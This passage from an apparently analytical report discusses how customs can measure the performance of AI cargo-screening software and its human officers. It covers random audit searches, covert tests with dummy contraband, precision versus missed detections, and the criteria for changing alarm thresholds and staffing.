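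Each round of retraining can strengthen feedback bias, because the software learns from loads that officers chose to search, and its flags then influence which loads they search next. To correct this bias, customs has to open some cargo that neither the software nor the officer selected, because better records of the officers' chosen searches cannot correct it.

### Opening cargo at random

Suppose that auditors pick 3,000 unflagged loads at random, search them thoroughly and find nothing. If a share p of all unflagged loads is illicit, the probability of finding nothing is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

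p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 percent.

Because the auditors found no illicit loads among the unflagged ones they checked, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 unflagged load in 1,000 is illicit. If the share were higher, they would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding none.

This result does not rule out software that misses half of all illicit trucks. If 0.1 percent of the 74,950 unflagged trucks in every 100,000 were illicit, the software would miss 75, as many illicit trucks as it flags. At the example's true share of 0.033 percent, the auditors would expect one find in 3,000 searches and would have a 37 percent chance of finding nothing. To show that the share was no higher than 0.033 percent, they would need about 9,000 searches without a find. A single find in 3,000 searches would raise the upper limit on the share to about 0.16 percent.

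At two hours each, 3,000 searches would take 6,000 hours, more than three years' work for one person. At the $500 assumed earlier for a needless detention, they would cost about $1.5 million, most of it for harmless cargo. The one expected find would be worth $250,000 on the same assumptions, so the main benefit of the searches is the information they provide.

How auditors choose and search the loads matters as much as how many they search. A computer should select the loads, since officers asked to pick at random may avoid those that are tedious to unpack. The officer should record her verdict on the image before she learns that the load is in the sample, so that the search tests her judgement as well as the software. The search team should not know which searches are random, because they may search less carefully if they expect to find nothing. If the team overlooks a fifth of the contraband,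 finding nothing in 3,000 searches puts the upper limit on the contraband rate at 0.125 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Auditors should also open some of the flagged trucks that officers released. In the example, about 1 in 1,500 of those trucks is illicit, compared with 1 in 4,300 of the unflagged trucks they released, so auditors would find more illicit trucks per search by opening flagged trucks than unflagged ones. Opening flagged trucks is also the only way to discover correct flags that officers dismissed.

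Covert tests would be a cheaper way than random openings to measure how often officers catch packages in known hiding places. Airports already test their checkpoints this way, by secretly sending through simulated explosives and other prohibited items. If customs sent 30 trucks with dummy packages across the border and officers caught 20, the estimated hit rate would be 67 percent, give or take 17 percentage points. Customs would have to search about 30,000 trucks at random to find 30 illicit loads. Covert tests also show whether the search team finds the package after the image reader has spotted it. But they cannot reveal a hiding method that nobody in customs has thought of, so random openings are still needed.

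### What published measures leave out

The "hit rate" that Utpat and colleagues report for India is the share of AI predictions that lead to finds, which this report calls precision. Like search results, it doesn't count what was missed. They say the rate rose but give no figures, and they publish nothing on how much the models miss.

Precision can rise while detection gets worse. In the earlier example, moving from the middle to the strict alarm threshold raises precision from 0.30 to 0.76 percent, but the software then misses 62 of every 100 illicit loads instead of 25. An administration that judged the software by precision alone would see the gain but not the additional missed loads. The example doesn't show that this happened in India, where precision may have risen because the models improved. A published hit rate on inserted contraband would help determine whether detection got worse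 there.

In the United States, CBP set three main requirements for its scanning systems in 2015, according to Benedict. The systems had to be available 95 percent of the time, CBP had to inspect all commercial vehicles and containers designated as high-risk, and it had to keep inspecting all targeted containers, cargo and international mail. But CBP never clearly defined "high-risk" or what the third requirement involved. Officials told GAO that they had reported no data on the second or third requirement because they were unsure how the agency had intended to measure them.

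CBP did measure availability, which averaged 90 percent in fiscal year 2024. Just over half of the individual scanners met the target.

GAO closed its recommendation after CBP replaced the two undefined requirements with the measures of downtime and breakdowns described earlier. All three current measures concern the machines. Even the two requirements CBP dropped would have measured how much cargo officers inspected, but not how much contraband they missed.

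A more useful set of measures would combine the hit rate on inserted contraband, the number of fruitless searches, the results of random openings and the time officers have for each image. Administrations should publish the number of random openings along with the finds, because finding nothing in 50 searches means very little.

### When to change the threshold, display or staffing

These measurements are useful only if someone acts on them. The administration should decide in advance which results would prompt a change, so that managers cannot explain away bad ones. The table lists possible signs that a change is needed at the hypothetical crossing.

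| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more finds in 3,000 random openings of unflagged cargo | The software misses more than expected | A more lenient threshold, or retraining |
| Search teams regularly fail to reach the trucks that officers refer | More referrals than search slots | A stricter threshold, or ranking by expected benefit |
| Officers find far more of the unflagged contraband when the output is hidden | The absence of a flag reassures them too much | A display that lists what the software checked, or one that shows its output later |
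| Officers miss contraband outside a wrongly placed box | The box narrows their search | A separate verdict on the rest of the load |
| Hit rates on inserted contraband fall late in a shift or when queues are long | Tiredness or hurry | More readers, shorter sessions or fewer images |

Four finds would be meaningful because the auditors expect only one, and would find four or more by chance about 2 percent of the time. They should examine the four loads before anyone changes the threshold. If the loads scored just below it, a slightly lower threshold would have caught them. If all four involved a new hiding place and scored very low, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms, and the developers should retrain the software instead.

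If searches are backlogged because officers fear blame for dismissing a flag and so refer almost every flagged truck, a stricter threshold will shorten the queue but won't reduce their fear.

To plan staffing, managers need to compare officers' results at different points in a shift. European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of reading baggage images, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). A customs command centre could compare hit rates in the first 20 minutes with those in the second hour. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent reliably, it would need about 400 inserted threats in each period. If 20 officers each saw four a day, this would take about two weeks.

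A run of fruitless searches is weaker evidence of a fault in the software than officers may think. An officer at the crossing who uses flags well finds contraband in about 1 of every 125 flagged trucks she searches. It would take about 380 such searches in a row without a find for the probability of such a run by chance to fall to 5 percent. A crossing with 500 trucks a day would make that many searches in under two weeks. If only 1 truck in 10,000 were illicit, it would take more than three months, and inserted contraband would reveal a fault much sooner.

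The administration should change one thing at a time and repeat the 200-image test with new images after each change. If it moves the threshold and redesigns the screen in the same week, it will not know which change affected the results. Officers also need to know about a new threshold and its error rates before their next shift.
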